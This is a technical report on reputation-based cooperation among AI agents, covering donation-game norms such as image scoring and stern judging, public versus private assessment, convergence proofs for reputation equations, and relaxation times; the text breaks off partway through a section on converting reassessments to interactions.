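# Reputation among AI agents: image scoring, private assessment and the speed of convergence

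## Indirect reciprocity and the rules for judging others

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation sustained by reputation. An agent helps a stranger without expecting that stranger to return the favor, and others later help the agent because they think well of it. Richard Alexander, the biologist who coined the term, considered it the basis of human moral systems. Since the 1980s, economists, biologists and mathematicians have used small games to find out when it works and when free riders ruin it.

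An AI agent that buys, books or shares data for its user often meets agents run by other people with little prospect of meeting them again, so it can neither repay a favour nor punish a slight. One question is whether reputation can make such agents cooperate. Another is whether one may analyse them as though all reputations had settled before anyone changed strategy. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, observe that models of indirect reciprocity generally make that assumption, so much of the theory of reputation depends on it. There are other reasons for care in applying the theory to AI agents. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of agents whose decisions come from large language models, criticises the classic models for holding norms fixed and for often assuming central monitoring, which a decentralised system lacks.

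### The donation game

Theorists model helping with the donation game, which pairs two agents at random from a large population, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can help, which gives the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the donor, or refuse, which leaves both payoffs unchanged. If c is 1 and b is 3, two agents that are each donor once and recipient once end up with 2 apiece if both help and 0 if both refuse. But in any single game the donor saves 1 by refusing, and the recipient will almost certainly never meet that donor again, so it can't retaliate.

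In indirect reciprocity, someone other than the recipient can return a donor's help. An observer, a third party who sees the donor's action, assigns the donor a good or bad reputation. Later donors can check that reputation before deciding whether to help.

Most models put three strategies into the population: unconditional cooperators, who always intend to help; unconditional defectors, who never help; and discriminators, who help recipients they see as good and refuse those they see as bad. Morsky and colleagues write the shares of the three as x, y and z, which add up to one. Only discriminators give anyone a reason to care about reputation, because the other two types treat good and bad recipients alike.

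The models allow for two kinds of error. An execution error occurs when an agent intends to donate but fails to, which happens with probability e1. In these models, an agent that intends to refuse never donates by mistake. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) explains that an agent that means to help may lack the resources, whereas refusing takes none. An assessment error occurs when a reputation is recorded as its opposite, which happens with probability e2.

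An observer records an agent that intends to help a good recipient as good if both steps go right, or if both go wrong and the mistakes cancel. The probability of this is (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1·e2, which is 90.5% when both error rates are 5%. So even in a population where every agent means well, nearly one in ten has a bad reputation at any time, and the others keep meeting these agents. Observers therefore often have to judge an agent that has met a bad recipient, and the norms differ on how they should do so.

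### Five norms

A norm is the rule observers use to assign a donor a new reputation based on the donor's action and sometimes the recipient's reputation. Five norms dominate the literature.

| Norm | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
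| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Staying | good | bad | no change | no change |

The norms all have the same entries in the first two columns, so they differ only in how they judge helping the bad and refusing to help them. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* therefore identifies each of the first four norms with a pair of zeros and ones. Two judgements with two possible answers each make four combinations, so no other norms are possible if the observer must reach a verdict. Staying requires that the observer be allowed to withhold one.

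Suppose a discriminator refuses to help a recipient because the recipient has a bad reputation. Under simple standing and stern judging, the refuser gets a good reputation because the refusal counts as justified. Under staying, its reputation doesn't change. Under image scoring and shunning, it gets a bad reputation, and the next discriminator to meet it will refuse to help it and get a bad reputation too. Sasaki and colleagues say of image scoring that "a bad image is contagious", and they call this predicament the scoring dilemma.

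An unconditional cooperator that helps the same bad recipient is judged good under image scoring and simple standing, and bad under stern judging and shunning. Simple standing is lenient, because a donor that meets a bad recipient loses its good reputation only if an observer makes a mistake. Shunning is strict, because such a donor is judged bad whatever it does. Under stern judging, exactly one action in each encounter earns a good reputation.

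Theorists rank norms by how much the observer has to know. A first-order norm needs only the donor's action, and image scoring is the standard example. A second-order norm also needs the recipient's reputation, as simple standing, stern judging and shunning do. A third-order norm takes in the donor's own previous reputation too. (Morsky and colleagues count from zero, so that image scoring is "zeroth order" in their paper and the other four are first order.)

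### One opinion or many

The table does not specify whose opinion of the recipient counts. All agents share one opinion of each agent under public assessment, while under private assessment each agent forms its own, so opinions of the same agent can differ.

For example, three agents, A, B and C, are all discriminators and initially rate one another as good. C sees A help B, but makes an assessment error and records A as bad.

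Under private assessment, only C mistakenly rates A as bad, and B still rates A as good. When C next has the chance to help A, it refuses, which is correct given its own view of A. B sees C refuse a good recipient and so rates C as bad under all five norms. A single mistake has now deprived A of a donation and C of its good reputation with B, who will refuse to help C in turn. If B had instead met A first and helped it while C watched, C would have seen B help a recipient it considered bad. C would then have rated B as bad too under stern judging or shunning, but not under simple standing or image scoring.

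Under public assessment, C's mistake enters the shared record, and everyone now considers A bad. A still suffers for something it did not do. But when C refuses to help A, everyone agrees that A was bad, so C's reputation is unharmed under simple standing or stern judging. A can recover by later helping a good recipient. Sharing opinions therefore keeps an error about one agent from causing a dispute between two others, though it does not prevent the error itself. Image scoring is a special case because the observer ignores the recipient's reputation when judging. Morsky and colleagues find that its reputation equations are the same under public and private assessment.

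Public assessment needs a way to give everyone the same verdict. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) have one witness judge each donation and pass the verdict to everyone else without error. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* notes that shared reputations arise naturally when a central authority does all the assessing, and *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* explicitly treats that authority as an institution that broadcasts its judgements. A platform that publishes one rating for each AI agent would come close to this. Agents that each keep a log of what they have seen would be assessing one another privately.

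### From image scoring to the leading eight

The modern theory starts with *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998). In its model, each player has a whole-number score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. A player's strategy is a threshold k, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least k. The first simulation started with 100 players with random thresholds and ran 125 games per generation. Helping gave the recipient a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.1 to the helper, and players left offspring in proportion to their total payoffs. By generation 166, every player had the threshold k = 0, the most discriminating of the cooperative thresholds.

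That result did not hold under mutation, when a few offspring adopted random new strategies. Instead, the population cycled endlessly. Unconditional cooperators do as well as discriminators when there are no defectors, so they spread by chance until defectors could exploit them. Discriminators then drove out the defectors, and the cycle repeated.

Nowak and Sigmund also tested a version in which each player kept its own image of the others, and only the recipient and about ten random onlookers updated their view of a donor. Averaged over time, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. The share fell because a smaller fraction of a larger group sees any one act. For a mathematical analysis, they reduced the score to two values set by the donor's last action, which is the version of image scoring in the table. They found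 that cooperation can last only if an agent's probability of knowing a recipient's image exceeds c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, agents would have to know the image of more than a third of those they meet.

They knew that a discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer lowers its own score. In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a rule that avoids this problem. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help someone in good standing. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts, a donor can therefore refuse a recipient who has lost good standing without harming its own. *A tale of two defectors* then compared the two rules and found that once the model includes errors, standing can support indirect reciprocity but image scoring cannot. Standing does, however, require observers to have more information.

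In papers of 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all social norms up to third order, rather than comparing selected ones, and assumed public assessment throughout. A third-order judgement depends on the donor's action, the donor's reputation and the recipient's reputation. That makes eight possible situations and 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging them. What a donor does can depend on both reputations, which makes four situations and 2⁴ = 16 ways of acting. Together these give 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, known as the "leading eight", bring cooperation close to 100% when everyone follows them and errors are rare, and no rare alternative strategy can invade.

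Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, sum up what the eight have in common:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good by doing so.
- Whoever refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor may refuse a bad recipient without losing its reputation.
- A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient.

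The leading eight norms differ only in how they judge three cases: a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that refuses to help a bad recipient. Each case can be judged good or bad, and the eight norms cover all 2³ = 8 combinations. They include simple standing and stern judging, the only two that ignore the donor's previous reputation. One of the third-order norms is in substance the same as staying, since it leaves the donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient is bad. Image scoring and shunning are excluded because both assign a bad reputation to a good donor that refuses to help a bad recipient.

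People's judgements do not fully match the leading eight. Glynatsi and colleagues describe human behaviour as largely in line with the four principles, but the evidence on justified refusal as mixed. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments in which many participants seemed to judge by the action alone. They used this finding as part of their case for staying, which does not require the observer to make the hardest judgement.

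Pacheco and colleagues instead compared norms by making them compete. They simulated 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe with its own norm drawn from the 256 third-order possibilities. Within a tribe, members copied strategies that earned more. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the loser's norm shifted piece by piece towards the winner's. Across 500 runs for each value of the benefit, the same norm kept emerging, whichever form of conflict they used. It was second-order, although third-order norms were available, and they named it stern judging because it combines prompt punishment with prompt forgiveness.

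### Fast reputations, slow strategies

Simulations like these play the games out. Solving the model mathematically is circular, because payoffs depend on reputations, reputations depend on the mix of strategies, and the mix changes with payoffs. Theorists get around this with time-scale separation, the assumption that reputations reach equilibrium before the mix of strategies changes noticeably. They hold the shares of cooperators, defectors and discriminators fixed and solve for the resulting reputations. Then they calculate each strategy's payoff at those reputations, slightly increase the shares of strategies with above-average payoffs, and solve again.

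Morsky and colleagues give two justifications for assuming that reputations settle before agents change strategy. The first is that agents may interact many times in their lives, or change strategy only rarely, which gives reputations time to settle. Sasaki and colleagues assume infinitely many games per lifetime and average payoffs over all of them, so games played before reputations settle don't affect the average. The second justification is that agents cannot fully assess what a strategy earns until reputations have settled, so they cannot sensibly compare strategies and imitate better ones before then.

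The argument from many interactions is quantitative, so one can check it for a given population. The argument from comparison seems weaker. It gives a careful imitator a reason to wait, but the game doesn't require imitators to be careful, and a developer may replace the model behind an AI agent for reasons unrelated to its earnings in donation games.

Indirect reciprocity does not obviously need time-scale separation, the assumption that reputations settle before selection acts. In the first simulation by Nowak and Sigmund, 125 games among 100 players gave each player an average of 1.25 turns as donor per generation. Only a donor's score changes, so more than a quarter of the players would have had no turn and kept their initial score of zero. Reputations were far from settled when selection acted, but cooperation still prevailed, partly because players with k = 0 helped newcomers, whose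 score was zero. Without time-scale separation, however, theorists cannot justify computing payoffs at equilibrium, and they still rely on it. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), which extends the theory to three-player games, introduces rare mutants only after the resident population's reputations have settled.

### What "stable" can mean

The literature uses one word for three properties, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

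For a fixed mix of strategies, the reputation equations have a reputation equilibrium, a share of good reputations that stays constant over time. The equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a disturbance. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) describes the usual case, in which a population with a single strategy has one stable equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Morsky and colleagues proved that reputations converge to a unique equilibrium under each of the five norms in the table, for any mix of the three strategies.

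A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Glynatsi and colleagues require that a tiny minority using any other strategy earn strictly less. Stability therefore depends on payoffs, and settled reputations do not guarantee it. For example, in a population of unconditional cooperators under image scoring, with both error rates at 5%, the share of good reputations settles at 90.5%. A lone defector then receives as many donations as everyone else but never makes one. With c = 1 and b = 3, it earns 2.85 for each pair of turns as donor and recipient, while its neighbours earn 1.9, so defection will spread. Reputations also settle in a population of unconditional defectors, where nobody helps anyone and 5% of members are rated good by mistake.

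A norm can also be stable against other norms. The analysis by Glynatsi and colleagues cannot test this, because under public assessment a deviant agent can change how it acts but not how it is judged in the shared record. Testing it requires a model in which groups or individuals with different norms meet, like the tribes of Pacheco and colleagues. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses separately when discriminators resist unconditional strategies and which norms prevail over others. The two results need not match. All of the leading eight can resist rare strategies, but stern judging was the only one of them to emerge from the contest between tribes.

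## The equations of reputation and the proof that they converge

Time-scale separation requires reputations to have an equilibrium and to reach it. Theorists worked out the equilibria before anyone had checked that reputations reach them. Sasaki and colleagues, for instance, wrote down the conditions under which the shares of good reputations stay constant, solved them, and assumed that reputations update fast enough to be at equilibrium already. But an equilibrium can be unstable, in which case a small disturbance would move reputations away from it. Morsky and colleagues turned the same probabilities of good and bad judgements into differential equations, which also describe how reputations change away from equilibrium.

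The equations track g_x, g_y and g_z, the shares of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and discriminators, respectively, that have a good reputation. If x, y and z are the shares of these three strategies in the population, then the share of the whole population with a good reputation is g = x·g_x + y·g_y + z·g_z. This is also the probability that a random recipient has a good reputation. The shares x, y and z stay fixed throughout.

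The symbol e stands for e2, and ε stands for (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1·e2, the probability that an agent who means to help a good recipient is recorded as good. If both errors have a probability of 1%, then e = 0.01 and ε = 0.9802. All the numerical examples below use these values.

### From one judgement to an equation

Under image scoring, the share g_x of unconditional cooperators seen as good rises when an observer reassesses a bad cooperator as good, which has probability (1 − g_x)·ε. It falls when an observer reassesses a good cooperator as bad, which has probability g_x·(1 − ε). The difference between the two probabilities is ε − g_x.

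The same cancellation happens for every strategy, whenever the observer must reach a verdict. If one unit of time is one reassessment, the good share changes at a rate equal to the probability that a new judgement is good, minus the current good share. Deriving an equation therefore only requires finding that probability.

Under image scoring, that probability is ε for a cooperator. A defector never helps, so it gets a good reputation only through an assessment error, with probability e. A discriminator meets a good recipient with probability g and tries to help. Otherwise it refuses, and then it too needs an assessment error to look good. The three equations are:

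dg_x/dt = ε − g_x

dg_y/dt = e − g_y

dg_z/dt = εg + e(1 − g) − g_z

Simple standing treats encounters with good recipients in the same way. When the recipient is bad, the donor deserves a good reputation whatever it does, and gets one unless the observer makes a mistake, which gives a probability of 1 − e. Under public assessment:

dg_x/dt = εg + (1 − e)(1 − g) − g_x

dg_y/dt = eg + (1 − e)(1 − g) − g_y

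dg_z/dt = εg + (1 − e)(1 − g) − g_z

Cooperators and discriminators now have identical equations. They behave differently only towards bad recipients, and simple standing ignores that difference.

All five norms judge encounters with a good recipient in the same way, so the probability of a good judgement there is ε for cooperators and discriminators and e for defectors. The remaining public equations also require the probabilities for encounters with a bad recipient, which are given in the table below.

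| Norm | Cooperator | Defector | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | ε | e | e |
| Shunning | e | e | e |
| Simple standing | 1 − e | 1 − e | 1 − e |
| Stern judging | 1 − ε | 1 − e | 1 − e |
| Staying | no judgement | no judgement | no judgement |

Under stern judging, a donor who helps a bad recipient should get a bad reputation. A cooperator who tries to help one is therefore judged good only if exactly one of the two errors occurs, which gives the entry 1 − ε. Under staying, reputations can change only in encounters with good recipients, which are a fraction g of all encounters. The equation for cooperators, for example, becomes dg_x/dt = (ε − g_x)·g.

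### Where public reputations settle

For the four norms that always reach a verdict, the three public equations collapse into one. Let p be the probability that a donor of random type looks good after meeting a good recipient, and q the same probability after meeting a bad one. Averaging the equations over the population gives

dg/dt = pg + q(1 − g) − g

and setting the right-hand side to zero gives the reputation equilibrium

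g* = q / (1 − p + q).

This formula gives each equilibrium that Morsky and colleagues list for these norms under public assessment. Donors who meet good recipients turn out bad with probability 1 − p, and donors who meet bad recipients turn out good with probability q. g* is the share of good agents at which the number of donors who turn out bad after meeting good recipients equals the number who turn out good after meeting bad ones.

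In a population of only discriminators, 1 − p is 0.0198 under all four norms. Under image scoring, q is 0.01, because a discriminator refuses to help a bad recipient and then looks good only through an assessment error. The good share is 0.01/0.0298, or about 34%. Under simple standing, q is 0.99 and the good share is 98%. Stern judging also gives 98%, because the two norms differ only on whether helping a bad recipient is good, and discriminators never help bad recipients. Shunning matches image scoring at 34% for the same reason. Staying has its own formula, g* = ε(1 − y) + ey, which gives 98% here.

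Under image scoring, making errors rarer does not raise the share of good reputations, which stays near one third when both kinds of error are rare and equally likely. Either kind can turn a good reputation bad, but only an assessment error can turn a bad one good, so a good reputation is about twice as likely to turn bad as a bad one is to turn good.

### Why private opinions need another variable

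*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) explains that under public assessment, a single variable, the fraction of members in good standing, can describe a population because everyone shares the same opinions of one another.

Under private assessment, a discriminator acts on its own opinion of the recipient, and the observer judges the act by its own, which may differ. Suppose each agent sees 80% of the others as good. If they all see the same 80% as good, two agents both approve of a random recipient 80% of the time. If their opinions are unrelated, they both approve only 64% of the time, and many refusals that seem justified to the discriminator will look unjustified to the observer. Since g is the same in both cases, the private equations must include g2, the probability that two agents both see a third as good.

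For a discriminator under simple standing, there are now three cases:

- The donor and the observer both see the recipient as good, with probability g2. The donor tries to help and gets a good reputation with probability ε.
- The observer sees the recipient as good but the donor doesn't, with probability g − g2. The donor refuses, and only an assessment error, with probability e, can save its reputation.
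- The observer sees the recipient as bad, with probability 1 − g. Any action is acceptable, so the donor gets a good reputation with probability 1 − e.

Adding these up gives

dg_z/dt = εg2 + e(g − g2) + (1 − e)(1 − g) − g_z.

If all agents agreed, g2 would equal g and the equation would reduce to the public one. The equations for cooperators and defectors are the same as in the public case, because these agents never consult a reputation before acting.

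The new variable needs equations of its own. Morsky and colleagues split it by strategy, so that g_x2 is the probability that two observers both see a given cooperator as good, and they define g_y2 and g_z2 in the same way. Suppose one observer reassesses a cooperator while the other keeps its opinion. The fresh judgement does not depend on what the other observer thinks, so the two probabilities multiply:

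dg_x2/dt = [εg + (1 − e)(1 − g)]·g_x − g_x2.

If the second observer also reassesses at the same pace, the right-hand side doubles, which changes how fast agreement settles but not its equilibrium value. At equilibrium the term in brackets equals g_x, so g_x2 equals g_x squared. This means that once reputations have settled, two observers' opinions of any one cooperator are statistically independent.

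The same holds for discriminators. In a population of only discriminators, we can therefore replace g2 with g², which gives the quadratic equation 0.9702g² − 1.98g + 0.99 = 0. Its solutions are 0.876 and 1.165, and only the first can be a share. Private assessment lowers the good share under simple standing from 98% to 88%, and any two observers disagree about roughly 22% of agents.

For a general mix, the equilibrium under private simple standing is

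g* = [1 − e + (ε − e)z·g2] / [2 − 2e − (ε − e)x].

The preprint's formula lacks the final x. As printed, it would put the share of agents with a good reputation above 1 in a population made up entirely of discriminators. The preprint's differential equations for simple standing are correct, although their derivation in the text contains a few algebraic slips.

Stern judging has four cases, because the observer also judges what the donor does to a bad recipient. If half of all agents look good to any given observer and opinions are independent, each combination of the donor's and the observer's opinions has a probability of one quarter. The probabilities of a good judgement in the four cases are ε, e, 1 − ε and 1 − e, which average one half whatever the error rates. Cooperators and defectors also average one half. The equilibrium under private stern judging is therefore 50% for every strategy,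 whatever the mix of strategies.

### Settled but uninformative

The next table gives the equilibrium good share of discriminators in an all-discriminator population and the good share of a lone unconditional defector in the same population. Comparing the two shows how much a reputation reveals.

| Norm | Discriminators, public | Lone defector, public | Discriminators, private | Lone defector, private |
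|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 34% | 1% | 34% | 1% |
| Shunning | 34% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Staying | 98% | 1% | 34% | 1% |
| Simple standing | 98% | 3% | 88% | 13% |
| Stern judging | 98% | 3% | 50% | 50% |

Under public simple standing or stern judging, a donor who checks a reputation learns nearly everything it needs to know. Reputations are less informative under private simple standing, but they still separate the two types well. Under private stern judging they don't separate the types at all, since a defector is as likely to look good as anyone else. Shunning also fails when opinions are private, because almost everyone looks bad.

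At the equilibrium, g2 is one quarter, which rules out the possibility that everyone agrees on which half of the agents are good. Reputations would then be very useful despite averaging 50%, but g2 would be one half. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* reaches the same conclusion by a different method. It derives the distribution of individuals' "goodness", meaning the proportion of the population that regards each one as good. Under private stern judging, about half the population approves of any given agent, whatever the error rates.

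These reputations have still converged as the theorem defines it, and they return to 50% if disturbed. Anyone who cites the convergence result as evidence that a reputation system works would also need to show that the settled reputations distinguish helpers from free riders.

The image-scoring row shows the scoring dilemma. Discriminators have a good reputation 34% of the time, whereas a lone unconditional cooperator among them would have one 98% of the time.

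### Why the public systems converge

For the four norms with a linear public equation, one can write down the whole path of the good share:

g(t) = g* + [g(0) − g*]·exp(−(1 − p + q)t).

Since p is less than 1 whenever errors occur, the exponent is negative, and the distance to g* shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time. Once g has settled, the equation for each strategy is a constant minus its own good share, so the three shares settle too. Convergence is global, meaning that it does not depend on where reputations began.

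Morsky and colleagues reach this result using eigenvalues, a method that also works when no explicit solution is available. They compute the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in each variable affects the rates of change of all the variables. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which small disturbances grow or decay. If all of them have negative real parts, every small disturbance dies out. In the public systems other than staying, the eigenvalues are −1, −1 and −(1 − p + q). Convergence is slow when the last is close to zero, as it is for image scoring among discriminators.

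Staying is not linear, because its equations multiply reputations together. Averaged over the population, they become

dg/dt = [ε(1 − y) + ey − g]·g

which is the logistic equation familiar from population growth. It has a second equilibrium at zero. If nobody has a good reputation, observers never judge anyone, and everyone stays bad for ever. That equilibrium is unstable, since even a tiny share of good agents will grow until it reaches the positive equilibrium. So public staying also converges from every starting point except zero itself.

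### What the proof shows for private opinions

With private opinions, the equations have six variables and contain products such as g·g_x. Morsky and colleagues calculate the Jacobian at the equilibrium and find its characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the eigenvalues. Under simple standing, three eigenvalues are −1. The other three solve the cubic equation λ³ + c2·λ² + c1·λ + c0 = 0, whose coefficients depend on the errors and the mix of strategies.

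The proof needs only the signs of the real parts of the cubic's roots, and the Routh–Hurwitz criterion determines these from the coefficients without solving the cubic. For a cubic in this form, all roots have negative real parts exactly when the three coefficients are positive and c2·c1 is greater than c0. In the all-discriminator example, c2 is 3.13, c1 is 2.41 and c0 is 0.28. All three are positive and c2·c1 is about 7.5, well above c0, so the equilibrium meets the criterion.

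Morsky and colleagues use inequalities to extend the test to every mix of strategies and all error rates between zero and one half. Shunning also gives a cubic. Stern judging gives a polynomial of degree four, for which the criterion has an additional condition. Staying gives a quadratic and again has an unstable equilibrium at zero. Image scoring needs no separate treatment because its private and public equations are the same.

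This result is weaker than the one for public assessment. The eigenvalues show that reputations return to the equilibrium after a small disturbance, but in a nonlinear system they can't rule out a cycle further away that never approaches it. So when Morsky and colleagues write that reputations converge "whether assessments are public or private", their claim about private assessment rests on local stability. Their formulas for private shunning and simple standing also contain the unknown g2, so the formulas alone don't show that the equilibrium is unique.

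Both gaps can be closed for a population of discriminators under private simple standing. The quadratic above has only one solution between 0 and 1, so the equilibrium is unique. Bendixson's criterion rules out cycles in a two-variable system if the sum of each variable's effect on its own rate of change has the same sign everywhere. Here the two variables are g and g2, and the sum is −2.98 + 0.97g, which is negative for every possible g. Since there is one equilibrium and there are no cycles, reputations converge to 88% from any starting point. The criterion does not carry over to the six variables of a mixed population, where global convergence seems likely but needs another argument.

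A shorter proof works when everyone follows one strategy and opinions are public. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, describe such a population by a single equation whose right-hand side is at most quadratic in the share of good agents. The right-hand side is positive when no agents are good, because mistaken judgements make some good, and negative when all agents are good, because mistakes make some bad. Since it is at most quadratic, it crosses zero exactly once in between, and that crossing is a stable equilibrium.

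The argument covers every norm up to third order, including norms that assign reputations at random with fixed probabilities. Murase and Hilbe also let observers revise the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. Glynatsi and colleagues later used the same argument when they derived their conditions for evolutionary stability. But neither paper considers a resident population with several strategies, so neither can replace Morsky and colleagues' analysis of mixed populations.

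### The assumptions

The equations describe an infinite population in continuous time, where shares change smoothly and settle at an equilibrium. In a group of 20 agents with public reputations, one changed verdict moves the good share by five percentage points, so the share would keep fluctuating around an equilibrium even in the best case. Morsky and colleagues consider the approximation reasonable for large populations that update in short steps, and leave open whether small ones converge.

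The population is also well mixed, so every donor meets a good recipient with the same probability g, whichever strategy it follows and whomever it met before. An agent that deals mostly with a few regular partners would meet good recipients with a different probability, so the averages in the equations would not describe its situation.

The theorem assumes that reputations take two values and that everyone judges by the same norm. It does not cover the original scores of Nowak and Sigmund, which could be any whole number, or a population in which some observers use image scoring and others stern judging. It also does not cover games with more than two players. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* allows for several equilibria in such games and, when there are several, analyses the stable one with the highest share of good reputations.

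The equations for private assessment also assume that two observers' judgements are independent, as though each had watched a different donation. Two observers who watch the same failed donation would both mark the donor down, so their opinions would agree more often than g2 allows.

The theorem also requires the assumption that errors occur. If discriminators under image scoring never make mistakes, a donor who meets a good recipient becomes good and a donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad, so the average good share does not change. If it starts at 70%, it stays at 70%, and every other starting share is an equilibrium as well. Mistakes remove this dependence on the starting point. Glynatsi and colleagues note that in their own model, assessment errors make the long-run reputations independent of the initial ones.

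Finally, the theorem assumes that the mix of strategies stays constant while reputations change. It therefore cannot by itself justify time-scale separation, the assumption that reputations settle much faster than strategies change. The speed at which reputations settle depends on the size of the eigenvalues, and the proof uses only their sign.

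## How many interactions reputations need to settle

If a disturbance to reputations decays at rate r, it falls to about 37% of its original size after 1/r reassessments, a period called the relaxation time. After three relaxation times, about 5% is left. The eigenvalue closest to zero determines how long reputations take to settle, because its part of the disturbance decays most slowly.

Morsky and colleagues list the eigenvalues but give no relaxation times. The times below were calculated for this report by inverting the eigenvalues of the published equations, again with both errors at 1%.

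### Relaxation times under the five norms

Under image scoring, reputations settle more slowly as the share of discriminators, z, rises. The slowest rate is 1 − (ε − e)z. If a third of the population are discriminators, the rate is 0.68 and the relaxation time is about 1.5 reassessments. With the same error rates but only discriminators in the population, the rate falls to 0.03 and the relaxation time rises to about 34 reassessments.

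The next table gives relaxation times in a population of only discriminators.

| Norm | Public | Private, as published | Private, both observers reassessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Shunning | 34 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Staying | 1.0 | about 200 | 100 |
| Simple standing | 1.0 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Stern judging | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The table has two columns for private assessment because the published equations let only one of two observers reassess at a time, which sets how fast agreement changes. If both reassess, the relaxation time for simple standing falls from 7.1 to 3.6. The actual time in a given system depends on how its observers work, so the private figures are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best.

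The times for staying count every observed donation, including those that produce no verdict because the observer considers the recipient bad. Private staying is so slow because only about a third of recipients look good to any given observer, so two out of three donations don't change the donor's reputation with that observer. When an observer does give a verdict, refusing a recipient the observer considers good counts against the donor, much as it would under image scoring. Private staying therefore takes about three times as long as image scoring, or about 100 observed donations compared with 34.

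The order changes with other mixes of agents. Public stern judging takes about 25 reassessments to settle in a population of only unconditional cooperators, and public staying takes about 9 observed donations if 90% of agents are defectors. Public simple standing is the only public system with a relaxation time of 1 for every mix. A short relaxation time doesn't by itself make a system good, since private shunning settles almost at once with nearly everyone rated bad.

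### Why image scoring is slow

Under image scoring, barring errors, a discriminator that acts as donor ends up with the same reputation as its recipient, so bad reputations pass from agent to agent.

On average, one donor decides whether to help an agent with a bad reputation before that agent is reassessed. If the donor is a discriminator, its chance of ending up with a bad reputation is 97 percentage points higher than if the recipient had been good. So in a population of discriminators, one bad reputation leads to an average of 0.97 others, those lead to 0.97² more, and so on. Including the first, the total is 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 34, the same number as the relaxation time. Unconditional cooperators and defectors don't pass on bad reputations this way because their actions don't depend on the recipient. If only a third of the population are discriminators, the total is 1.5.

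Under the leading eight, the chain hardly starts. *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (Murase, Kim and Baek, 2021) explains that a bad player can almost always recover a good reputation by helping a good player, and nearly everyone it meets is good.

Since only errors end the chain in a population of discriminators, rarer errors slow convergence. With both error rates at 5%, the relaxation time under image scoring is about 7 reassessments. At 1% it is 34, and at 0.1% it is over 330. A monitoring system that cut both error rates from 1% to 0.1% would leave the final share of good reputations near one third, but the population would take about ten times as long to reach it.

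Slow relaxation also explains the low equilibrium. In a population of discriminators with public reputations, the equilibrium share of bad agents equals the rate at which errors spoil good reputations divided by the relaxation rate. Errors spoil good reputations equally fast under image scoring and simple standing, so their equilibria differ only because their relaxation rates do.

Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, find a related pattern in a model where observers update the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. When donor and recipient updates are equally common, the norms that keep everyone good without errors have an eigenvalue of −1, −1/2 or zero at the state where everyone is good. If the eigenvalue is −1 or −1/2, errors of size μ reduce cooperation by an amount proportional to μ. If it is zero, the reduction is proportional to the square root of μ, which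 is much larger when μ is small.

Cooperation can be high even when reputations settle slowly. Murase and colleagues searched more than 30 billion norms with three public reputations (good, neutral and bad) and found about two million that were evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative over a wide range of benefits. In 2,139 of these, only errors change the split between good and neutral agents, so the split freezes as the error rate approaches zero. This does little harm because good and neutral agents cooperate with one another and bad reputations still clear quickly. Slow convergence matters when the slow part of the reputation system decides who gets help, as it does under image scoring.

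### Cooperation that does not last

Suppose a population of discriminators uses image scoring and everyone starts with a good reputation, a natural choice for a platform with new members. The share of agents with a good reputation then follows g(t) = 0.336 + 0.664·exp(−0.0298t), falling towards an equilibrium of 0.336. If everyone starts with a bad reputation instead, this share rises towards the same equilibrium.

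| Reassessments per agent | Good share, all good at first | Good share, all bad at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 9% |
| 20 | 70% | 15% |
| 50 | 49% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 32% |
| 200 | 34% | 33% |

In the first population, agents help in about 90% of encounters over the first ten reassessments per agent, but in only 33% in the long run. The early cooperation is left over from the initial reputations, and it declines even though no agent changes strategy and no free rider enters. A measurement taken over those first ten reassessments would therefore mostly reflect the starting point.

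The second column of shares suggests a way to check convergence without knowing any eigenvalue, which is to run the same agents twice, once with everyone good at first and once with everyone bad. After ten reassessments the two runs still differ by 74 percentage points, so neither figure can be the equilibrium. Under public simple standing, the run that starts all bad reaches 93% good after three reassessments, against an equilibrium of 98%.

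### From reassessments to interactions

An observer reassesses an agent only when it sees the agent act. If an observer sees a given donation with probability q (not the q in the equilibrium formula), the agent must act as donor 1/q times on average for each reassessment. The number of times it must act as donor for its reputation to settle is therefore the relaxation time divided by q.

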